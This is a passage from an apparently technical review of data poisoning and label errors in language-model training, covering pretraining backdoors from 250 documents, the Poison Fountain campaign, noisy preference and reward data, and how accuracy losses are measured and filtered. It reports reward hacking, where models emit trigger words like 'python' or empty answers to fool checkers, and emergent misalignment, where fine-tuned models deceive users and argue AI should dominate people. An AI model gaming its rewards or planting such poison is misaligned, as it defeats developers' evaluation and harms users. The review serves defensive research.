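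After training on popular junk, the model gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong science answers, though the figure was above 70% for the other models too. The extra training may therefore have changed how the model answers as well as what it can do.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. After Xing and colleagues increased the instruction data to 50,000 examples, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on science. They conclude that the decline is deeply embedded, but they tried only modest amounts of repair data. Feedback from a stronger model returned the rate of skipped reasoning to about normal, although that model also supplied some of the reasoning.

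The experiment further trained a finished model on only a small batch of text, and the percentages are shares of that batch. They do not show the effect of mixing the same share of junk into trillions of tokens from the start of training. The study also used ordinary posts, so an attacker who wrote text to harm the model might do more damage.

### What 250 documents can do

In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes. The documents planted a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack was designed to leave all other output unchanged, so the figure is not an estimate of how many bad pages would ruin a model.

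Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained an extract from a real document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and repeated each setting three times.

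The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the next-token loss and rises sharply when text becomes gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model.

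Without the trigger, the gibberish models still wrote coherent text. The evidence that their general abilities survived is limited to this, because Souly and colleagues did not run standard benchmarks on them. They did run benchmarks on a poisoned version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on all seven benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean model's.

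The number of poisoned documents can stay constant as the training data grows because the trigger does not occur in ordinary text. Clean documents contain no examples of what should follow the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken what the model learns about it. An attack on the model's general performance has to change predictions in ordinary contexts, where every clean document adds evidence for the right answer, so the amount of poison would probably have to grow with the training data. Ru and colleagues used a share of random tokens about 125,000 times as large as the share of poison in the trigger attack, and still raised the loss by only 1%.

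The backdoors may not last, either. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not show that either one survives realistic versions of the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, aims to damage AI models by offering web crawlers computer code with subtle errors. Such code is more likely to work for this purpose than gibberish because it looks like working code up to the error, so the training data ends up with both correct and incorrect continuations of similar code.

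The same overlap also limits the attack. A model trained on many correct versions of a common routine will still be more likely to generate those than a few broken ones, especially if the errors vary. The campaign would have a better chance with rarely used software, for which there is little correct code. The 250-document result is weak evidence that the campaign would work, because the broken code is meant to affect ordinary programming without a trigger. The broken code also has to get through the developer's filtering.

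Buggy code from a released model would not show that the campaign had worked, because models also learn bugs from ordinary programmers' code and make mistakes of their own. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the poisoned code. For a commercial model, only its developer could normally do this.

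## Wrong answers in fine-tuning, preference and reward data

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it further on much smaller datasets, where a few hundred bad examples can make up a noticeable share. Random errors at these later stages have done fairly little harm, but errors with a consistent pattern do more. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a grading flaw that the model learned to exploit reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

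### Three stages and their errors

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on questions paired with example answers. This stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, applied to the answer. If an example answer contains an error, such as a false tax deadline, training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

In preference training, annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers can use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, or they can train the language model on them directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used direct method, minimises this loss for each pair:

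−log σ(*βm*)

Here *m* is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, *β* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An error is a reversed label, which changes the sign of *m* so that training favours the worse answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to a problem and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The checker may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program against tests, or use another language model to judge the solution. Training then raises the probability of solutions that scored above the average for that problem. The checker can reward a wrong solution (a false positive) or give 0 to a correct one (a false negative), as when the model wrote "0.5" and the key has "1/2".

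### Why each bad example counts for more

The 250 documents that planted a backdoor during pretraining were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The same number of bad examples would be 4.2% of each 6,000-example set on which Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning tends to use the same examples more than once. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) trained models on 11,265 examples for five passes. The examples also have the same question-and-answer form as the assistant's later work, so a bad habit learned from them can affect answers on any subject.

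On the other hand, a pretrained model already knows many of the right answers, and the wrong ones have to override that knowledge. The experiments at these stages measure the two effects together, and none compares the damage from the same errors in pretraining and in fine-tuning.

### Irrelevant and contradictory answers

Scaria and colleagues replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers in their training set and fine-tuned models of up to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. They tested wrong content on 12 models already trained to follow instructions.

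In the irrelevant version, each affected question received the answer to some other question. In the counterfactual version, a language model wrote answers in the requested format whose content contradicted the request. For example, it would list the three smallest countries when asked for the three largest.

Average accuracy fell gradually from 80% to zero as the share of irrelevant answers rose to 100%. The models still mostly stayed on topic when 75% of the answers were irrelevant. Irrelevant answers have no consistent relation to their questions, so the only pattern that helps the model predict a reply comes from the correct answers, which are absent at 100%.

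Contradicting the question is a pattern that models can learn, and many did when only a quarter of the training answers were counterfactual. When the share was high, about 70% of their replies contradicted the question and their accuracy settled near 25%. Larger models learned the pattern better. Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate of the 12 models before this training, was among those that lost the most accuracy.

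Scaria and colleagues compared these models with the original models before fine-tuning, not with models fine-tuned on the clean version of the same data. Some of the loss may therefore come from fine-tuning itself.

### Reasoning with mistakes in it

Developers also fine-tune models on worked solutions, called reasoning traces. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on different mixtures of right and wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems. A larger model wrote both kinds. The right ones reached the correct answer, while the wrong ones were thoroughly wrong, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. The table shows the best accuracy each mixture reached on 500 test problems.

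| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% |
| Written by the larger model, correct final answers | 23% |
| Same, with 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| Same, with 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| Same, with 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 8% |

When a quarter of its training solutions were flawed, the model matched the one trained on human solutions. This is a weak baseline, because Gemma-2-2B also scored 17% without fine-tuning when its prompt included four solved examples. Compared with unflawed solutions from the same source, the flawed quarter lowered the score by five points and removed most of the benefit.

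The human solutions were correct but written in a style that was hard for the model to predict. When the larger model paraphrased them, accuracy rose to 20%.

Solutions with wrong final answers can still be useful for training. Chandra and colleagues also trained on ordinary failed attempts, which often contain a single error among correct steps, and reached 19%. On easier school problems, training on failed attempts gave 40%, slightly better than the 38% from successful ones. In a small manual check, six of ten failed attempts had only minor problems, while four of ten successful ones were fundamentally flawed.

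Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach an exact target. Models trained on failed attempts scored 16%, compared with 36% for models trained on successful ones.

### How much GPT-4o tolerated

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health and legal questions, with between 10% and 90% of the answers wrong. They write in the abstract that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance", but in the results section they call the effect of the same amount insignificant.

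The tables mostly support the results section. The following figures are counts of poor or dangerous replies to about 100 test questions in each field, as rated by another language model. The wrong answers in the training data were obvious ones.

| Share of wrong answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
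| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The damage remained small up to 25% and grew quickly beyond 50%, when wrong answers became the majority.

The number of replies rated excellent gives the abstract some support. In finance, it fell from 89 for the original GPT-4o to 16 with 10% wrong answers. But it barely changed with more wrong answers (14 at 25% and 17 at 50%), so they do not seem to be the cause. Fine-tuning on these examples may have lowered the quality of the replies whether or not the examples were correct. The study cannot show whether it did, because it did not include a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. The point marked "100% correct" in its graphs is the original GPT-4o.

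Subtly wrong answers did less damage than obviously wrong ones at most of the proportions tested. When 75% of the legal training answers were subtly wrong, 10 of 100 replies were poor or dangerous, compared with 41 when the same share were obviously wrong. The model that judged the replies may have missed some subtle errors.

### Harmful answers to unrelated questions

Wrong answers in one narrow field can also make a model behave harmfully in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues and by OpenAI, in which variants of GPT-4 learned to write insecure code. On unrelated prompts, the models then gave unsafe advice, deceived users and argued that AI should dominate people.

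Ouyang and colleagues found a similar effect in their finance models. When 90% of the training answers were wrong, the models gave harmful replies to 22.5% of unrelated questions if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. One such reply was to pour water on burning oil. When 75% of the answers were wrong, the rates were 9.5% and 5.0%, and at 50% or less they were zero. The code models gave no harmful replies on this test at any share of wrong answers, so the study did not reproduce the earlier result with insecure code.

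An attacker would need a large share of the data to cause this effect in finance. When 75% of the data contained obvious errors, more than half of the finance replies were already poor or dangerous, which a developer would notice in testing. Subtle errors are harder to catch, because at the same share only 3 of 50 finance replies were poor or dangerous, about the same rate as on the unrelated questions.

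### Reversed preferences

Preference data contain many errors even without an attack. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimated error rates of 19–37% for paid annotators and 15–41% for AI systems that follow written principles, where an error is a disagreement with a reference such as an expert's judgement.

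To measure the effect of wrong labels, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to label which of two answers was better, then reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels. They used DPO to train a language model with 770 million parameters on summaries and dialogue. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model rated the trained model's answer above the same model's answer before DPO.

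Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Preference training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it slightly worse at 50%.

This shape fits the way two-class label noise weakens the signal. A noise rate of η multiplies the signal by 1 − 2η, which is 0.6 at 20% noise, 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

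Other experiments stopped at 30% or 40% and found modest losses. The table gives DPO win rates on Anthropic HH and UFB from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), and on Plasma Plan from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). Each dataset has its own opponent or judge, so win rates are not comparable across columns.

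| Share of labels reversed | Anthropic HH | UFB | Plasma Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% | – |
| 10% | – | – | 83.0% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% | 81.5% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% | – |

*ROPO* (2024) reports a much larger loss for DPO, whose win rate fell 14.4% when 20% of the labels were wrong. Errors already present in the labels may explain part of the difference between studies. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, reversing a random 20% brings the true error rate to 35%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because their reward model defined which labels were correct.

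A model can also learn much less from the comparisons even when its win rate changes only modestly. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measures how often a model ranks two answers correctly. For cDPO, a version of DPO adapted to noisy labels, this accuracy fell from 63.5% to 55.3% when 40% of the pairs were reversed. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

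Gao and colleagues also tested errors that fall mostly on answers of similar quality, and errors from an inaccurate reward model. Both did about as much harm as random reversals at the same rate. All three kinds of error are undirected, so these results are little guide to the harm an attacker could do by choosing the errors deliberately, for instance by always preferring answers with a particular flaw.

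### Random errors in rewards

In RLVR, let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. A correct solution then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Training compares solutions with their group's average, so it responds to the difference between the two:

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect checker has *J* = 1. If *J* is between 0 and 1, the model still learns to prefer correct solutions, but more slowly. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if *J* is negative, it learns to prefer wrong solutions.

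*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and gives error rates for real checkers. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* was 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its *J* was 0.50.

Some models can learn despite heavy random noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed all rewards on 40% of the training questions (*J* = 0.2). Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, and reached 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

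*J* also doesn't distinguish between false negatives and false positives. In a coding experiment with *J* = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Training on noisy rewards can also damage other abilities. In another study in the review, a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

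### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of the accuracy it reached when trained on correct ones. Some researchers concluded from such results that the quality of the training answers hardly matters.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had sometimes failed to match the same answer in another format. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Training on these gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other groups of competition problems.

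A loss of 9 points seems small when every answer is wrong, so Zhu and Kang also trained the same model with a reward for putting its final answer in the required box, whatever the answer was. This worked as well as training with the wrong answer key, or slightly better. The model had apparently learned only the expected format from the wrong key, and no mathematics. Comparing the results only with the untrained model would have made the errors look harmless.

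The effect of incorrect rewards also depends on the base model. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen MATH-500 during pretraining, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to a side effect of the training algorithm or to the model's existing strength, and the cause is still unsettled.

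Random reversals reward many different wrong solutions to a question, while a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the base model, so the model already tended to give them. When trained on these answers, it earned more than twice as much reward as it did with the correct key, and it explored fewer alternatives. Using random whole numbers as answers did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started.

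The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that correcting the rewards recovers most of the loss from random errors, but Zhu and Kang found that such a correction did not reliably help when the answer keys were wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 372 (62%) were faulty. They corrected these and trained five large models on each version. The models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test. This is strong evidence that ordinary errors hurt performance, because Zhu and Kang changed nothing except the faulty examples.

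### Errors the model can exploit

The worst results come from false positives that the model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any solution containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead rewarded solutions that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

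Some real checkers also have exploitable flaws. One language model used as a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers.

Other false positives do little damage because the model cannot learn a repeatable behavior from them. Weak tests in a set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

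The error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the risk. It can be low if the model rarely produces the trigger, and training then makes the trigger more common. Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to produce the trigger at all cannot exploit the flaw. An attacker who supplies tests or grading rules would need to plant only one reliable flaw that the model is likely to come across, rather than corrupt many rewards.

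## How the loss of reliability is measured

An accuracy drop is simple to compute but easy to misread. Two equally good models can differ by half a percentage point on a test of 10,000 items by chance alone. A real loss can also go unnoticed if the test labels are wrong or the damage affects only one class.

### What to compare the poisoned model with

Measurement starts with a test set that the attacker cannot change. A developer can collect it from a separate source and check the labels by hand. The measured drop in accuracy also depends on whether the developer has clean data for choosing the training settings. A developer with clean data can stop training before the network memorises wrong labels, and will see a much smaller drop than one who lets training finish.

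Researchers need to compare the attacked model with two baselines. Comparing it with the same model trained only on clean data gives the total drop in accuracy. Comparing it with a model trained with the same number of random errors gives the part of that drop caused by the attacker's choice of errors. For example, the perturbations of Fowl and colleagues lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 88 points, while random noise of the same strength would have lowered it by only about 4.

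The clean baseline depends on whether the attacker replaces data or adds to it. Suppose a developer has 50,000 images and the poison fraction is 20%. Replacement leaves 40,000 clean images, while addition keeps all 50,000 and adds 12,500 poisoned ones. Replacement therefore does harm both by introducing bad examples and by removing good ones. Training a model on only the 40,000 clean images separates the two effects.

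When Huang and colleagues perturbed a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, the model's accuracy was 0.6 points lower than with the clean originals, but 0.6 points higher than with those images left out. When researchers add corrupted examples to the clean data instead of replacing part of it, they also have to state whether they extended the training so that the model saw each clean example as often as before.

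Testing one poison level also reveals little about the others. GPT-4o gave few bad answers after fine-tuning on data that was 25% wrong, but got worse quickly once more than half was wrong. Researchers therefore train at several levels, starting from zero, and plot accuracy against poison level. Each level needs several training runs, because the random starting parameters and the order of the examples also affect accuracy. If runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, researchers can detect a drop of about 0.3 points with five clean and five poisoned runs.

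### How large a drop has to be

A test set is a sample of all the inputs the model might meet, so its accuracy varies with the items that happen to be in it. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* items, the standard error of this variation is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 95% on 10,000 test items is 0.22 percentage points. If two models take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 0.31 points. The difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 0.6 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A true drop of exactly 0.6 points would be significant only half the time. A drop must be about 0.9 points to be detected in 80% of tests.

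Developers can do better by giving both models the same items. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which model is better, so McNemar's test counts only the disagreements. Let *b* be the number of items that only the clean model gets right, and *c* the number that only the poisoned model gets right. Then

accuracy drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

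Suppose the clean model makes 500 errors on a test of 10,000 items and the poisoned model makes 540, and both models get 370 of the same items wrong. Then the poisoned model alone gets 170 items wrong (*b*), and the clean model alone gets 130 wrong (*c*). Accuracy drops by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The drop is 2.3 standard errors, so it counts as significant. If each model were tested on a separate set of 10,000 items, the same drop would be only 1.3 standard errors.

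Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The paired test typically needed less than half as many questions (the median ratio was 2.15). Even so, among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, four of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

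Language models add another source of random variation because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired test. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

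However, repeated answers to the same question do not count as new questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these tests, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for the repetition. All these tests also compare two particular models, so if each comes from a single training run, a statistically significant difference may be due to variation between runs rather than the poison.

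### Errors in the test labels

Suppose a test has two classes and a random share η of its labels are wrong. A model with true accuracy *a* then matches the label in two cases, when it is right about a correctly labelled item and when it is wrong about a mislabelled one:

measured accuracy = (1 − η)*a* + η(1 − *a*) = η + (1 − 2η)*a*

If 10% of the test labels in a two-class task are flipped, true accuracies of 95% and 90% are measured as 86% and 82%. The measured drop is 4 points instead of 5, so the label errors hide a fifth of the damage. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, a wrong prediction rarely matches a wrong label, and the hidden share falls to about a ninth.

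Errors in the test labels can make the attack appear to have improved the model if they match the errors the model learned. Suppose a developer splits a contaminated pool into training and test data, and 60% of the cat photographs in both parts are labelled "dog". A model that calls every cat a dog scores 60% on the test cats, higher than the 40% scored by a model that recognises every cat.

Even standard test sets contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten of them. A program flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw,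 a collection of sketches. The rate for CIFAR-10 was 0.54%, so wrong test labels could have had only a small effect on the many poisoning experiments that used it or MNIST.

The label error rate for ImageNet was 5.8%, but this is a lower limit because the workers saw only flagged images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports 11.1% from a later relabelling of every image and 15.7% from another. Guo also ran 66 classifiers on these images and found that 61% of the images they all got wrong were mislabelled. Some benchmark designers keep the examples that current models fail. A developer who used such a benchmark to check for damage might be measuring label errors more than ability.

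Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of models. But on the mislabelled examples, larger models predicted the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often than smaller models did. If the share of such examples in ImageNet rose by 6%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, so a developer testing on noisy labels could choose the worse model.

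Later audits have found similar problems in tests for language models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks. They flagged a question when stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with its official answer. They flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, or about 5%. The share was below 1% in multiple-choice mathematics and 32% in one set of chatbot comparisons. Makers of newer benchmarks had copied some of the errors from older datasets.

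Another language model classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or a matter of opinion. That check is not independent, since strong models may make the same mistakes. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), human experts reviewed questions flagged by a related method on nine benchmarks and found up to 84% of them faulty.

Preference data are harder to audit because the right answer is often debatable. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a check of the 450 most suspicious pairs among 8,552 in the Anthropic HH test data. One language model classified 191 of them as errors, but three models agreed on only 38.

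### Damage that the average does not show

If an attack makes a model fail on every example of one class, average accuracy falls by about 9.5 points when there are ten classes and the model started at 95%. With a thousand classes, it falls by less than 0.1 points, which is too small a drop for an ordinary test to detect.

A developer can check each class separately, but then has fewer examples for each check. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so at 80% accuracy the standard error for one class is almost 6 points. Testing a thousand classes at the 5% level also produces about 50 false alarms when nothing is wrong. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms, but the developer then needs more data to detect the same damage.

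Poisoning can make a model less reliable for a group that is not a labelled class. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks by Jagielski and colleagues on subpopulations, such as people who share a few characteristics or images that a model represents similarly. Smaller groups require proportionally fewer poisoned examples. The NIST taxonomy counts this as targeted poisoning, but the model becomes worse in general for the people in the group.

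#### Confidence

Many systems use a model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person. Calibration error measures how far that confidence is from the model's accuracy. To compute it, a developer groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

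Random label noise can harm calibration without lowering accuracy. If 20% of the training labels are wrong and the classes are easy to tell apart, a model that learns the label frequencies gives the right class a probability of 80%. The model is almost always right, but its calibration error is about 20 points. A system that sends cases below 90% confidence to a person would send all of them. A network that memorises the wrong labels can instead make mistakes with high confidence.

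Faulty answer keys distort this measure too, because a confident correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the scoring program treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Correcting such cases raised the measured accuracy of two language models by three and four points and made both look much better calibrated.

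#### Word overlap and next-token loss

Developers often score longer answers by how closely they resemble a reference answer. If the reference is "The treaty took effect in 1915", the answer "The treaty took effect in 1951" has the wrong date but matches five of the six words. More advanced methods compare numerical representations of meaning, but these scores also depend heavily on the topic, so a wrong answer on the right topic can still score well.

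Scaria and colleagues used both kinds of score on small models they had fine-tuned on answers that contradicted the question. Before this training, the models' answers averaged 76% similarity in meaning to the reference answers. After training on high shares of contradictory answers, similarity was still between 75% and 80%, although accuracy had fallen to about 25%. Nearly all the answers were also grammatically correct, so a developer who tracked only similarity and grammar would not have seen the damage.

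Next-token loss can also miss the effect of false statements because it averages over every token. Suppose a fact depends on one token in 10,000, and poisoning lowers the probability of the correct token from 90% to 1%. The loss on that token rises by 4.5, but the average rises by only 0.00045. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order, as it did with the Gaussian noise that Ru and colleagues added to pretraining text. Developers therefore need to test models directly on the tasks they care about.

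### Noticing an attack on a model in use

Vassilev and colleagues write that availability attacks are "usually detectable" through standard metrics, because the drop in performance is large. They add that detecting an attack only during testing or use may be less desirable than preventing it during training. Their claim about detectability fits the spam filter that misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, but it is weaker for slow, small or uneven damage.

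Suppose a developer retrains a model every week and rejects a new version only if it scores at least 0.6 points below the previous one. An attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.2 points a week would never trigger a rejection, but after a year the model would be about 10 points worse. Comparing each version with the original model would reveal the decline within weeks.

A small loss can matter when the model makes many decisions. For a system that handles a million cases a day, a 0.3-point drop in accuracy means 3,000 more errors a day. At 95% accuracy, detecting this drop in 80% of tests takes about 83,000 items per model if the two models are tested on different items, or about 26,000 if they are tested on the same items and disagree on 3% of them, as in the example above.

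Most developers don't learn the right answer to each case when the model is in use. They can have people check a random sample, but results on a fixed test set are easier to compare over time. The test set needs verified labels and enough examples from each important group. The developer should store it apart from the training data, in a place where neither an attacker nor an automatic retraining process can alter it. As the inputs change, the developer can add newly checked examples while keeping the original examples unchanged for comparison with earlier models.

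A small test will rarely find a significant difference, so a result of "no significant difference" does not show that a new model is safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful procedure by Kaplan for detecting whether technical changes affect a model's output. The procedure compares two samples from the same model to measure how often it raises a false alarm, and uses known changes to confirm that it can detect real ones. It also sets in advance how large a difference is acceptable. For poisoning, the known change could be made by training a copy of the model with a measured amount of bad data.

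If the acceptable drop is 0.5 points, for example, and the measured drop is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.17, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The model passes because the whole interval lies below 0.5. If the standard error were 0.4, the model would fail with the same measured drop, and the developer would need a larger test.

If a model fails, the developer can roll back to an earlier version. This restores the service but leaves the poison in the data, so the next retraining would bring the damage back. A developer who has kept dated copies of the data can find the bad batch by retraining without some of the recent ones. If only one of 16 weekly batches is bad, halving the number of possible batches each time finds it in four retrainings. This is affordable for a spam filter but not for a large language model. After slow poisoning, the latest versions may all be partly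 damaged, and the developer has to go back further and lose more of what the model learned from good data.

Finding the batch does not show whether anyone attacked the model, because a faulty sensor or a misunderstood labelling instruction could produce the same drop. If the batch does far more harm than the same number of random errors, its errors follow some pattern, but honest labellers also make patterned mistakes. To tell an attack from an accident, the developer has to find out where the examples came from.

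## Finding and removing bad examples in labelled datasets

Developers can try to remove or relabel bad examples before training, which researchers call data sanitization. Most methods look for examples that differ from the rest of their class, or whose labels disagree with a model's predictions. These methods work well against accidental errors and attackers who don't plan for them. But an attack designed to evade them raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data.

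### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose an attacker has added 1,800 poisoned images to the 60,000 clean ones in MNIST. A filter removes 90% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. That leaves 180 poisoned images in a set of 57,180, so the poisoned fraction falls from 2.9% to 0.3%. The developer also loses 3,000 clean images, nearly two thirds of everything the filter removed.

Filters can remove rare kinds of good example, because they mostly remove unusual examples. Losing a random 5% of the data would hardly matter, but if 5% of handwritten sevens have a bar through the stem, a filter that drops the most unusual 5% of sevens could remove nearly all the barred ones. The model would then do worse on barred sevens, though its average accuracy would barely change.

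The 90% detection rate also depends on the attacker. If the filter catches only 10% of the poisoned images, 1,620 of them remain (2.8%), and the developer still loses 3,000 good images.

### Removing outliers

The simplest filter computes the average of each class, measures how far every example lies from its class average, and drops the furthest few per cent. It would easily catch the single point that cancelled out a hundred correct ones in the regression example. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied this filter and four others:

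| Filter | What it measures for each example |
|---|---|
| Class centre | Distance from the average of its class |
| Slab | Distance from that average, but only along the line joining the two class averages |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison |
| Subspace | How much of the example the data's main patterns of variation leave unexplained |

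All five assume that poison looks different from clean data because, as Cinà and colleagues explain, an example has to differ greatly from others with the same label to change the model much.

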